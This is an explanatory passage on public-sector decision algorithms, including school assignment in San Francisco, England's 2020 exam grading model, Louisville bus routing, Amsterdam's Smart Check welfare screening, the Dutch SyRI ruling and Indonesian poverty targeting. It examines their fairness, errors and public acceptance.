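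This result is Pareto-efficient, because Chloe could move up only by taking a seat from Ana or Ben, who both have their first choice. The algorithm is also strategy-proof, so a family can't gain by misreporting its preferences. If Chloe had put Pine first, Ana and Ben would still have traded, and she would still have gone to Elm.

Chloe might still feel cheated, because Ben got the seat at Oak although she had higher priority there. Another common algorithm, deferred acceptance, ensures that nobody loses a seat to a pupil with lower priority. Pupils apply to schools in order of preference, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, dropping one if a pupil with higher priority applies later. Here it would send Ana to Oak, Ben to Pine and Chloe to Elm, but Ana and Ben would both get their second choice and would want to swap. Choosing between the two algorithms means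 deciding whether respecting priorities matters more than satisfying preferences.

### What families could know and reach

Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 San Francisco parents, read 12 Reddit threads about the system and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. The algorithm did well by its own standard, giving nearly two-thirds of applicants their first choice. The share was 96% among pupils with CTIP1 priority, who made up about 15% of applicants, and 58% among the others.

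But a first choice is only a proxy for a good school. Pupils with CTIP1 priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45% of third-graders met the state's standard in English. For other pupils the figure was 57%. The priority did help, since the average school in the CTIP1 pupils' own neighbourhoods was at about 32%, but it left a wide gap that the 96% success rate conceals. (Test scores are themselves a rough proxy for what a school offers, as Robertson and colleagues acknowledge.)

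The gap may exist partly because families can't use a school they can't get to. A parent without a car told the researchers that a district counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs. The family could rank any school in the city, but couldn't get to some of them because of the hill. The algorithm couldn't distinguish schools a family didn't want from schools the family couldn't reach.

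Families also had to learn about the schools before they could rank them. The district had 72 elementary programmes, and one parent compared visiting schools to a full-time job. Applicants with CTIP1 priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, other applicants 11.6, and white applicants 16.5. Poorer families may have ranked fewer schools because they had less time for research, but a family that is almost certain to get its first choice also has little reason to rank many others. The gap in test scores is stronger evidence that the system served families unequally.

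The guarantee that parents couldn't gain by gaming the system was of little use to those who didn't know about it or didn't believe it. None of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood how the algorithm worked, and many parents thought it was mostly or entirely random. Some heard from other parents that they should list as many schools as possible, while others heard that listing only two would improve their chances. Listing only two schools doesn't improve anyone's chances under this algorithm, and it leaves the family without a fallback if both fill up.

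The researchers recruited parents for these interviews through online groups, and most of those who described their background were well educated and on middle or high incomes. Even these parents were confused, though they had more time and resources than most. But the interviews can't explain why families in poorer neighbourhoods chose the schools they did.

Better information would not necessarily have reversed racial isolation, which was the district's first goal. The algorithm satisfies the preferences families submit, and in San Francisco those preferences differed by race and income. Suppose families in one racial group put Oak first, families in another put Elm first, and each school has room for everyone who wants it. The algorithm gives every child their first choice and segregates the schools completely.

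Robertson, Albiston and colleagues argue in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (2023), a later study of two neighbouring districts, that ranked lists let families express only what they want for themselves. A parent cannot use such a list to say, for example, that they would accept their second-choice school if it made the whole system more integrated.

### A system the board rejected but still uses

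In December 2018 the Board of Education voted unanimously to have staff look for alternatives that were more predictable and transparent and gave families better access to schools nearby (SFUSD, 2018). The vote did not end the algorithm's use. Two years later the board approved the zones. Rachel Norton, a board member who had co-written the 2018 resolution, said in SFUSD's *SF Board of Education Approves New Student Assignment Policy for Elementary Students* that the old policy had begun to suggest that some neighbourhoods' schools were not good.

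SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* called for the board to adopt final zone boundaries in spring 2025, but that April the district postponed the zones and kept citywide choice.

On 13 October 2026 the board chose Option C, which guarantees each elementary pupil a seat at a school near home. Families could still apply to language programmes and to schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade. The board rejected Option B, which would also have assigned everyone a neighbourhood school but would have let families apply to any other school with space. Maxwell reports that in a district survey with nearly 3,000 responses, 72% said Option B would meet their needs and 48% said Option C would, so at least a fifth must have said both would. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) reports that Superintendent Maria Su defended the decision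 by saying families should not have to "roll the dice".

Supporters on the board blamed school choice for some of the inequality, arguing that it lets families with time and resources seek out the stronger schools while schools in poorer neighbourhoods struggle to fill their seats. Board member Matt Alexander said the lottery gave some families a way out without fixing the schools they left.

Parents at the meeting feared that fewer choices would hurt lower-income families and people in the city's south-east. The application data partly support this fear. About 75% of the pupils who received CTIP1 priority in 2017 enrolled in schools outside the CTIP1 areas, and Option C could prevent many such enrolments. Neighbourhood assignment might still reduce segregation at schools that had become more segregated than their neighbourhoods, but only if the families living nearby enrol their children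 there.

The new plan therefore also assumes that the district can make every neighbourhood's school good enough for families to accept. SFUSD has promised to invest in all of them, starting with the most underserved. Many parents doubt that this will work. They hate the lottery and expect to hate its replacement more, according to *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026).

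If the board gives final approval in April 2027, the new system will begin with pupils who enrol in 2028–29. By then the old algorithm will have continued to assign pupils for nearly ten years after the board voted to replace it.

### How England graded exams that nobody sat

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. These included GCSEs, usually taken at 16 in England, and A levels, usually taken at 18, which decide most university places. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had advised holding socially distanced exams. The education secretary instead told it to produce grades from teachers' assessments without letting results rise much above 2019 levels, according to Taylor's *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* (2020).

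For each pupil in each subject, schools sent in the grade the pupil would most likely have achieved and the pupil's rank among classmates. Ofqual asked for rankings because research shows people judge relative ability better than absolute ability, according to its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A-level entries graded A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share graded B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Each such prediction can be reasonable even if the grades as a whole are too high. If three pupils each have a two-in-three chance of a B, a teacher may well predict three Bs, although the most likely result is two.

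Ofqual's solution, the Direct Centre Performance model, predicted the distribution of grades for each subject at each school. For a class whose earlier exam results were all on record, the calculation was

predicted share at a grade or above = past share at the school + (share expected from this year's pupils − share expected from past pupils).

The expected shares came from national data on how pupils with given GCSE results later did at A level. If a class had stronger GCSE results than earlier classes, its predicted grades went up. The exam boards then assigned the predicted grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them, and made a final adjustment to keep national results in line with previous years.

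In most classes of ordinary size, this calculation did not use the grades teachers had proposed. Ofqual considered that an advantage because a school could not gain by grading generously. But where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting current and past entries, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades because no statistical model could reliably predict grades for such small groups.

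The exception for small classes was large, since Ofqual's figures imply an average of about 15 pupils for each combination of school and subject (roughly 800,000 A-level entries across 52,736 combinations). Teachers' grades were usually higher than the model's, so pupils in small classes tended to do better. Taylor, who chaired Ofqual's board, acknowledged that this helped private schools in particular, but maintained that standardisation still reduced their advantage overall, compared with using teachers' grades for everybody.

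### A class graded on its school's record

Ofqual's report gives the example of a school where 89 pupils had taken a subject over three years. The last column below shows that record applied to an invented class of 30 with similar GCSE results, rounded to whole pupils.

| Grade | Past pupils | Past share at this grade or above | Grades available this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 6.7% | 2 |
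| A | 11 | 19.1% | 4 |
| B | 21 | 42.7% | 7 |
| C | 28 | 74.2% | 9 |
| D | 13 | 88.8% | 5 |
| E | 6 | 95.5% | 2 |
| U (fail) | 4 | 100% | 1 |

The pupil ranked seventh gets a B, even if her teachers are certain she would have earned an A. The pupil ranked thirtieth fails because four pupils in earlier years failed, even if the teachers predicted a C.

Suppose this year's class had better GCSEs than earlier classes, so that the national data predict 50% at B or above instead of 45%. The school's predicted share rises by five points to 47.7%, which gives 14 pupils a B or better instead of 13. The pupil ranked fourteenth moves up from a C to a B, even if the improvement in the class's GCSE results came entirely from other pupils. Ofqual stressed, accurately, that pupils' own GCSE results did not dictate their grades, but this also meant that excellent GCSEs could not protect a pupil from the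 school's weak past results.

The national total could be right even when many individual grades were wrong. Suppose two schools have ten pupils each. In past years, five pupils a year got an A at Hill School and one at Vale School. This year three pupils at each school would have earned an A in the exam, but nothing in their earlier results reveals the change, so the model awards five As at Hill and one at Vale. The total of six is correct, but two of the As go to Hill pupils who would not have earned them instead of two Vale pupils who would have.

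Ofqual had tested the model on results from 2019. Among schools with at least ten entries, it placed more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a pupil can lose a university place over one grade. Ofqual also assumed in these tests that the ranking of pupils within each school was correct. In 2020 the rankings came from teachers, who had no national training in how to produce them and many of whom were working from home.

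The regulator also checked whether the model favoured particular groups and found no evidence that it had introduced bias. However, Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off pupils at A and A*, and for poorer pupils at lower grades. In any case, comparing group averages would not reveal the problem at Vale School, where the pupils who lost out had the same background as their classmates and differed only in being better than the school's record.

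Taylor later wrote that Ofqual had worried about bright pupils in schools with a history of low results. It estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades, which would be some 1,600 A-level grades. It could not tell in advance which grades to change, so it left them to an appeals process.

### Why the grades lasted four days

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August 2020. Almost 40% of results were lower than teachers had proposed, according to a Guardian headline cited in *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021). Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of grades were the same as the teachers' or within one grade of them. That figure includes grades lowered by one step, so the great majority of the reductions were of a single grade.

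On 17 August the UK government and Ofqual abandoned the model, saying it had produced "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". The UK government's *Cancellation of GCSEs, AS and A levels in 2020* (2020) explains that pupils would get whichever was higher, their teachers' grade or the calculated grade. Nobody could get a lower grade than their teachers had given, so the share of A*s had to be at least the 13.9% that Ofqual had called implausible. The GCSE results published three days later followed the same rule.

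The government said that Ofqual had not anticipated the anomalies. In a statement to Parliament in September, Taylor said that Ofqual knew there would be some and had designed appeals to correct them. In his view, the approach failed "even in circumstances where it was operating exactly as we had intended".

When Ofqual consulted on the aims, 89% of respondents agreed with them, and Taylor says all the teaching unions backed the approach. As in Boston, agreement on the goal did not last once people saw particular results. Taylor's explanation is that people can easily believe a policy is fair overall and stop believing it once they feel its effects themselves.

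He also thought a better algorithm would have made little difference, because pupils would not accept a lower grade without a chance to show what they could do. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also introduced and withdrawn similar models, which supports his view.

*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias, puts more of the blame on Ofqual's design. It accepts that a regulator may correct teachers' grades using past differences between teachers' grades and exam results at the same school, provided that staff and grading habits have stayed much the same. It objects to making individual grades follow the school's record in such detail. Correcting for generous grading might lower every grade in a class slightly, but it would not require a student to fail because an earlier student had failed. This approach would probably have prevented some of the most indefensible results,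 but it would have relied on teachers' grades that Ofqual said it had no comparable data to test, and students would still have been unable to sit exams.

Ofqual had counted on autumn exams to give dissatisfied pupils that chance. But schools stayed closed for longer than it expected, and pupils who waited for the autumn could still lose their university places. Taylor wrote that this effectively removed the option for many and significantly reduced public acceptance of the calculated grades.

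### The first day of school in Louisville

Louisville's school district, Jefferson County Public Schools, was short of bus drivers. It hired AlphaRoute to cut its routes from 730 to about 600 for the school year that began in August 2023. To let each bus make more runs, the district moved from two main start times to nine, spread between 7:40 and 10:40. It also introduced a school-choice plan that let families in the mostly Black West End choose between a school near home and one further away. Neighbours who had caught the same bus could now need different ones.

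On 9 August, the first day of school, some children waited hours for a bus and the last of them got home just before 10 p.m. Superintendent Marty Pollio apologised and called it a "transportation disaster". The district closed its schools the next day, brought younger pupils back on 18 August and reopened high schools on 21 August.

The consultancy Prismatic Services carried out the audit that found the missing stops and the 30-second unloading time. A small error in unloading time matters more in an efficient plan. In an invented example, a bus makes three afternoon runs with 12 stops each. If each stop takes a minute instead of the planned 30 seconds, every run takes six minutes longer. If the bus has ten spare minutes between runs, it still starts each run on time. If it has no spare time, it starts its second run six minutes late and its third 12 minutes late, and drops off its last child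 18 minutes late.

Eighteen minutes is far too little to explain a child getting home at 10 p.m. The missing stops probably did more damage. A late driver can still finish the route, but somebody has to find a bus for a pupil who isn't on any route, and most buses in an efficient plan have no time to spare.

Boston had left more room for error by building more slack into its bus schedules and removing fewer than half of the buses its algorithm could have cut in the first year. Louisville cut about 18% of its routes all at once, while also introducing new start times and a new way of choosing schools. It had less freedom than Boston because it didn't have enough drivers to keep the extra routes.

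AlphaRoute acknowledged that the delays were unacceptable. It attributed them to large route changes, which it said the driver shortage had made necessary, combined with the new start times and the school-choice plan. This fairly describes how hard the job was, but it doesn't account for the errors in the data.

The auditors put much of the responsibility on the district's central office. The district had staff who knew how long children take to get off a bus and a board that could have asked whether nine start times were wise, but it made poor use of both.

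The driver shortage outlasted the routing plan, and in 2024 the board voted to end bus service to most of its magnet schools, which offer special programmes and draw pupils from across the district. An algorithm could reduce the number of drivers the district needed, but the 2023 plan could not deliver as large a reduction as promised.

### Omitted values and false assumptions

A false assumption makes a model mispredict what a plan will do, while an omitted value makes it rank plans wrongly even if every prediction is correct. Suppose a model that minimises buses recommends plan P because it predicts that P needs ten buses and plan Q needs twelve. If P turns out to need fourteen, the district can correct the data, rerun the model and get Q. If P does need only ten but families prefer Q because of childcare, better data on buses won't show why, and somebody has to add childcare to the objective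 function.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people would still have objected if the plan had worked as its designers predicted. In Louisville, most of the anger would have disappeared if the buses had been on time, though some families might still have disliked a 10:40 start. In Boston, the timetable never took effect, and families objected to what it would have done even if it had worked as planned.

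San Francisco's school assignment system relied on the assumption that families could learn about schools across the city and travel to them, but many could not. It also left integration out of its objective, so even with perfect information and free transport, families' segregated preferences would have produced segregated schools. The district could have addressed the first problem with buses and better information, but to pursue integration it would have had to give fewer families their first choice.

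England's grades are harder to classify. The model met its national target fairly well, with A and A* grades rising by only 2.4 percentage points, so its designers could say it had worked. But it left out pupils' chance to earn a grade by their own efforts. Ofqual knew this mattered and relied on the autumn exams to provide that chance, so the omission became much more serious when Ofqual's assumption about those exams proved false.

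People also tend to discover the two faults at different times. Boston families could see what the timetable had left out as soon as they read their school's new hours, so publishing a draft and asking families about it would have exposed the problem. But people can't tell from a bus timetable that the model allows too little time at each stop. A trial run can expose that error, as can a gradual introduction like the one Boston used for its routes.

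Sometimes the people closest to the work can spot a false assumption earlier and with less effort, as the San Francisco parent did with the hill and a Louisville district employee did with the unloading time.

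## Welfare algorithms that screen applicants and rank the poor

Before Amsterdam let an algorithm screen real welfare applicants, it consulted a council that represented them. The council told the city to stop the project, but the city continued for another twenty months and then stopped for other reasons.

### What Smart Check was meant to do

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit a home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, acknowledged to reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". Their joint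 investigation appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first decision. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find a real problem in a larger share of investigations. It estimated that the algorithm would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, since people who receive too much benefit may have to pay it back. Smart Check could not refuse anyone a benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide.

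Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### How the model scored applicants

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postal codes, which can act as a proxy for ethnic background.

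The model was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns from past cases how much each input should raise or lower the score, making many small corrections as it goes, and then adds up the contributions. (Some versions also add contributions for pairs of inputs.) The total s becomes a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. In an invented example, an applicant starts at −0.30, and the model adds 0.40 for having had three addresses, subtracts 0.10 for an earlier benefit and adds 0.35 for assets. The total of 0.35 converts to a score of 0.59, so the model flags the application. Without the contribution for addresses, the score would be 0.49 and the application would pass. A caseworker can therefore see exactly which factor pushed the score over the threshold, which is impossible with many other models. But this doesn't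 settle whether moving house is a fair reason to investigate someone.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' mistakes. If they had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often than others, the model might treat that group's typical characteristics as warning signs. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that the city admitted its label, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation.

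### Four ways to measure wrongful suspicion

The city could not legally give the reporters its applicants' data, so it ran their tests itself and sent back the totals. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged (statistical parity compares these) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
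| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. The fourth suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The measures conflict because the two groups were labelled as worth investigating at different rates, which the figures in the table imply were about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Suppose that, in both groups, a model catches 60% of the applications that merit investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it makes 282 correct flags and 159 wrong ones, so 36% of its flags are wrong. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it makes 360 correct flags and 120 wrong ones, so 25%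 are wrong. Even a model that matched every label would flag a larger share of non-Dutch applicants. If the labels reflect biased investigations, a perfect score on all of these measures would not make the model fair.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. This aim is reasonable, but the measure doesn't account for how many people in each group have done nothing wrong. Even if the non-Dutch share had fallen to 13.7% to match the Dutch share, applicants with nothing to investigate would have had a 34% chance of being flagged if they were non-Dutch, compared with 26% if they were Dutch.

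### Correcting the first model

In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

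To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. In one standard version of this method, cases with the same group and outcome share a weight, which is the number of them expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose the data contain 50 Western and 50 non-Western applicants, and investigators found a problem with 20 of the Western applicants and 30 of the non-Western ones. If nationality made no difference, there would be 25 in each group. Each Western case with a problem therefore gets a weight of 25/20 = 1.25, and each non-Western one gets 25/30, or about 0.83. The weights are reversed for cases without a problem. The model then learns from data in which nationality and outcome appear unrelated, so it is less likely to use other characteristics as proxies for nationality.

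After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share in testing, and the city's internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of large groups can hide unequal treatment within them. A hypothetical example with 100 people in each category shows how this can happen.

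| Wrongly flagged | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Non-Western | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Non-Western women are twice as likely as Western women to face a wrongful investigation, even though tests by nationality alone and by sex alone show no bias here. The city could also test for this combination, but each further division leaves fewer people in each category, which makes the results less reliable.

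### Why the Participation Council objected

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021 and failed to persuade it in two further meetings. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, the council advised the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

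Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections from the Council. The Council thought that treating characteristics such as age as signs of risk was discriminatory, and that the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

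The city acted on the first objection by removing age and other variables that could introduce bias. That improved the model, but the Council had asked the city to abandon it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have accepted Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system and that members feared another scandal. In their letter, however, the members argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

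The arithmetic supports some of this. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and an algorithm catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 24 fraudulent applications and about 49 honest ones, so two-thirds of those flagged are innocent. But caseworkers looking for rare fraud face the same problem, and Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes. The 3% figure is therefore a better argument for investigating fewer people, which the city also wanted, than for leaving the choice to caseworkers.

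The objection about democratic control is harder to answer. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project only after years of development, in the month officials had planned to start the pilot. In her view, the council "was being informed" and had no vote.

### What happened in the pilot

In spring and summer 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias returned, but in the other direction. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The reporters also found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking out the right ones.

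The algorithm probably flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. A score of 0.56 means a 56% chance of a problem among people like those in the training data. If half of those people had a problem but only 7% of real applicants do, an applicant with the same score has about a 9% chance of one. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved this, but it found the reversed bias harder to explain.

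Chance may explain some of the gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would appear in nearly one pilot in five even if the model treated men and women identically. But if the model made more mistakes, wrongly flagging three applicants in ten, a 22% gap would appear by chance in only about one pilot in a hundred.

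The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two. That weakens any claim that the model was either more or less accurate than caseworkers.

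In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning had wanted another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not say definitely that the model was not discriminating. The following April the city council agreed to end the project, which had cost an estimated €535,000, including a €35,000 contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

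A larger pilot with good results could have satisfied the alderman, who stopped the project, but it would not have answered the Participation Council's objections to processing so much personal data without democratic control. De Zwart used both kinds of argument in his advice to the city in November 2023. He thought the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it.

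### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. That bias was the city's best argument for Smart Check, and it is also an argument against stopping. In the Pulitzer Center article, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human officials. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

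This is a strong argument against stopping because of bias alone, since the algorithm should be compared with the system that will be used instead. It is a weaker answer to the Participation Council's objections. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the Council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The Council wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living and officials' distrust of applicants.

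The bias Amsterdam measured in its caseworkers is a reason to check results by group whether or not an algorithm is involved. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the fraud unit of the national benefits agency UWV had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The finding came from an internal analysis that the agency's board had held since December.

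Better predictions wouldn't necessarily have improved applicants' lives either. The Dutch government's economic policy bureau warns that results depend on the combination of the algorithm, the officials and the action they take, according to Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026). If investigators treated every flag as a sign of guilt, for instance, a more accurate model could do more harm than a less accurate one used by sympathetic staff.

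De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The national benefits office already uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. It offers them personal support, which more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. But the country's Court of Audit found serious flaws in the algorithm. Staff who investigate abuse could also read the notes from parents' conversations with their advisers, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). This access meant that data collected to help families could be reused for enforcement.

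### How a court stopped SyRI

The Participation Council could only advise, but a court had the power to stop SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), the national system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI drew on records from bodies such as the tax authority, welfare agencies and municipalities. The law allowed it to use 17 broad categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, describe how it worked:

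- A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced names with codes and combined the records.
- A secret risk model compared the records with a list of indicators. One example was a bank balance that rose sharply within a year.
- The Information Bureau restored the identities of people who looked suspicious and sent their details to the social affairs ministry.
- The ministry examined these cases by a method that was also secret, and sent risk reports to the agencies taking part.

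During the court case, the state explained that each indicator was worth points, with less probable indicators worth more, and that only people who scored above a cut-off became potential hits. It did not disclose the indicators or their points. The government had earlier refused to give parliament such details, arguing that fraudsters could use them to escape detection.

Several civil-society groups sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. The Hague District Court (2020) based its ruling on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life but allows a government to interfere with it when doing so serves a legitimate purpose and is necessary in a democratic society.

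The court agreed with the state that fraud was a serious problem and that the government could use new technology against it. It also rejected the claim that the state had to prove in advance that SyRI was effective. But it ruled against the legislation because the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life.

The court's main objection was secrecy. Nobody outside the government could check how the model chose suspects, and the law did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. The court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against such a report. It also found a risk of bias against poorer people and migrants, especially as the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It said that without access to the model it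 could not tell whether the safeguards were adequate.

The court also based its decision on the amount of data involved, finding it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not process. Each agency decided for itself whether its data were necessary for a project, and no independent body reviewed the project as a whole beforehand.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that the ruling was limited to the circumstances of the case and that its immediate effects were small. It did not forbid all welfare-fraud algorithms. Amsterdam, which was already developing Smart Check, addressed much of the court's criticism. It published the model's inputs, used far less data and commissioned a data-protection assessment. These steps made Smart Check easier to defend in court but did not persuade the Participation Council.

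### Who counts as poor in Indonesia

Officials in the Netherlands can check an applicant's income, but many people in poorer countries work informally and have no payslips. Their governments therefore often use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts how much a household consumes from things an official can easily observe. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared this method with asking villagers who was poor.

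Indonesia already had reason to look for alternatives. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money in the country's earlier cash programme went to households that were not poor enough to qualify, and that 47% of the poor received nothing. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of protests about who was on the lists.

The experiment covered 640 small communities with an average of 54 households each. In each, the government gave selected households a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3, or a little more than a day's wage. A lottery set the selection method for each community.

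In the first group, officials visited every home and recorded 49 indicators, such as the type of roof, whether the family owned a motorbike, and the education of the head of the household. A statistical method called regression had already estimated from earlier surveys how much each indicator was associated with consumption. An invented formula with three indicators might be

predicted monthly consumption per person = 200 + 150 × motorbike + 100 × brick walls − 30 × number of children

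in thousands of rupiah. A widow with one child, brick walls and her late husband's motorbike scores 420. A couple with two children, bamboo walls and no motorbike score 140, so they come first for the payment. The formula cannot detect that the widow has just lost her husband's wages. The real formulas explained, on average, 48% of the variation in consumption, which left plenty of room for mistakes of this kind.

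In the second group, residents ranked one another at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest households and the other for the best-off. He held up cards with the names of two households, asked which was better off, and pinned them to the string. Then he added the others one by one. The ranking took 1.7 hours on average, and 45% of households attended. The poorest households on the string received the money, up to a quota that neither the residents nor the facilitator knew in advance.

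The third group used a hybrid method. Residents ranked all the households, and officials then applied the formula to those ranked poorest, checking one and a half times as many households as could receive money.

### More errors but fewer complaints

The researchers had surveyed households' actual consumption beforehand. They counted an error when a household that consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices, received nothing, or when a household above that line received money. Across the three methods, 32% of households were misclassified. More than half of the poor households received nothing, and a fifth of the others received money.

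The community and hybrid methods, which both involved residents, had error rates three percentage points higher than the formula's, or one or two more misclassified households in a typical community. Residents did at least as well as the formula at finding the very poorest, and simulations suggested that the choice of method would not significantly change the national poverty rate.

The difference in people's reactions was much larger. Community ranking led to 60% fewer complaints than the formula. Residents suggested fewer changes to the list afterwards, and officials had far less difficulty handing out the money. Community ranking also cost less, at $110 per community including the value of residents' time, compared with $153 for the formula and $213 for the hybrid.

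Local leaders do not seem to have rigged the results. In half of the communities that held rankings, only a few leaders attended, and the error rate was the same as when everyone was invited. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money under community ranking than under the formula, regardless of how much they consumed.

Alatas and colleagues conclude that residents mainly had a different idea of poverty. The government's measure treats a widow and a young couple as equally poor if they consume the same amount per person. Residents tended to rank widowed households as poorer, and in general gave more weight to a family's ability to earn. Their rankings also agreed more closely with how households rated their own welfare. In the terms used for Boston's timetable, the residents had a different objective function, so some of their "errors" were errors only by the government's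 measure.

Residents' rankings contained information about consumption that the formula missed, so ignorance does not explain the gap in accuracy well. Tiredness explains some of it, because residents ranked the first households at each meeting more accurately than the formula did, by the government's measure, and did worse as the meeting went on. If their idea of poverty were the only cause, they should have made more errors from the start. Shorter meetings might have reduced the errors while still relying on residents' judgement.

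A different idea of poverty does not fully explain the drop in complaints either. People may also have accepted the list because they had helped to make it, or because challenging it would have meant criticising their neighbours. The payment was small too. With more money at stake, leaders would have had a stronger motive to favour their families, and those left out would have had more reason to complain.

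Besides involving residents, one alternative to a proxy means test is self-targeting, in which people have to apply for the benefit themselves. *Targeting the poor*, a report by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues for the evaluation body 3ie, describes a later Indonesian trial that also tested this method. In the trial, self-targeting reached poorer households than the proxy means test did and cost less to administer.

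### What EU law now requires

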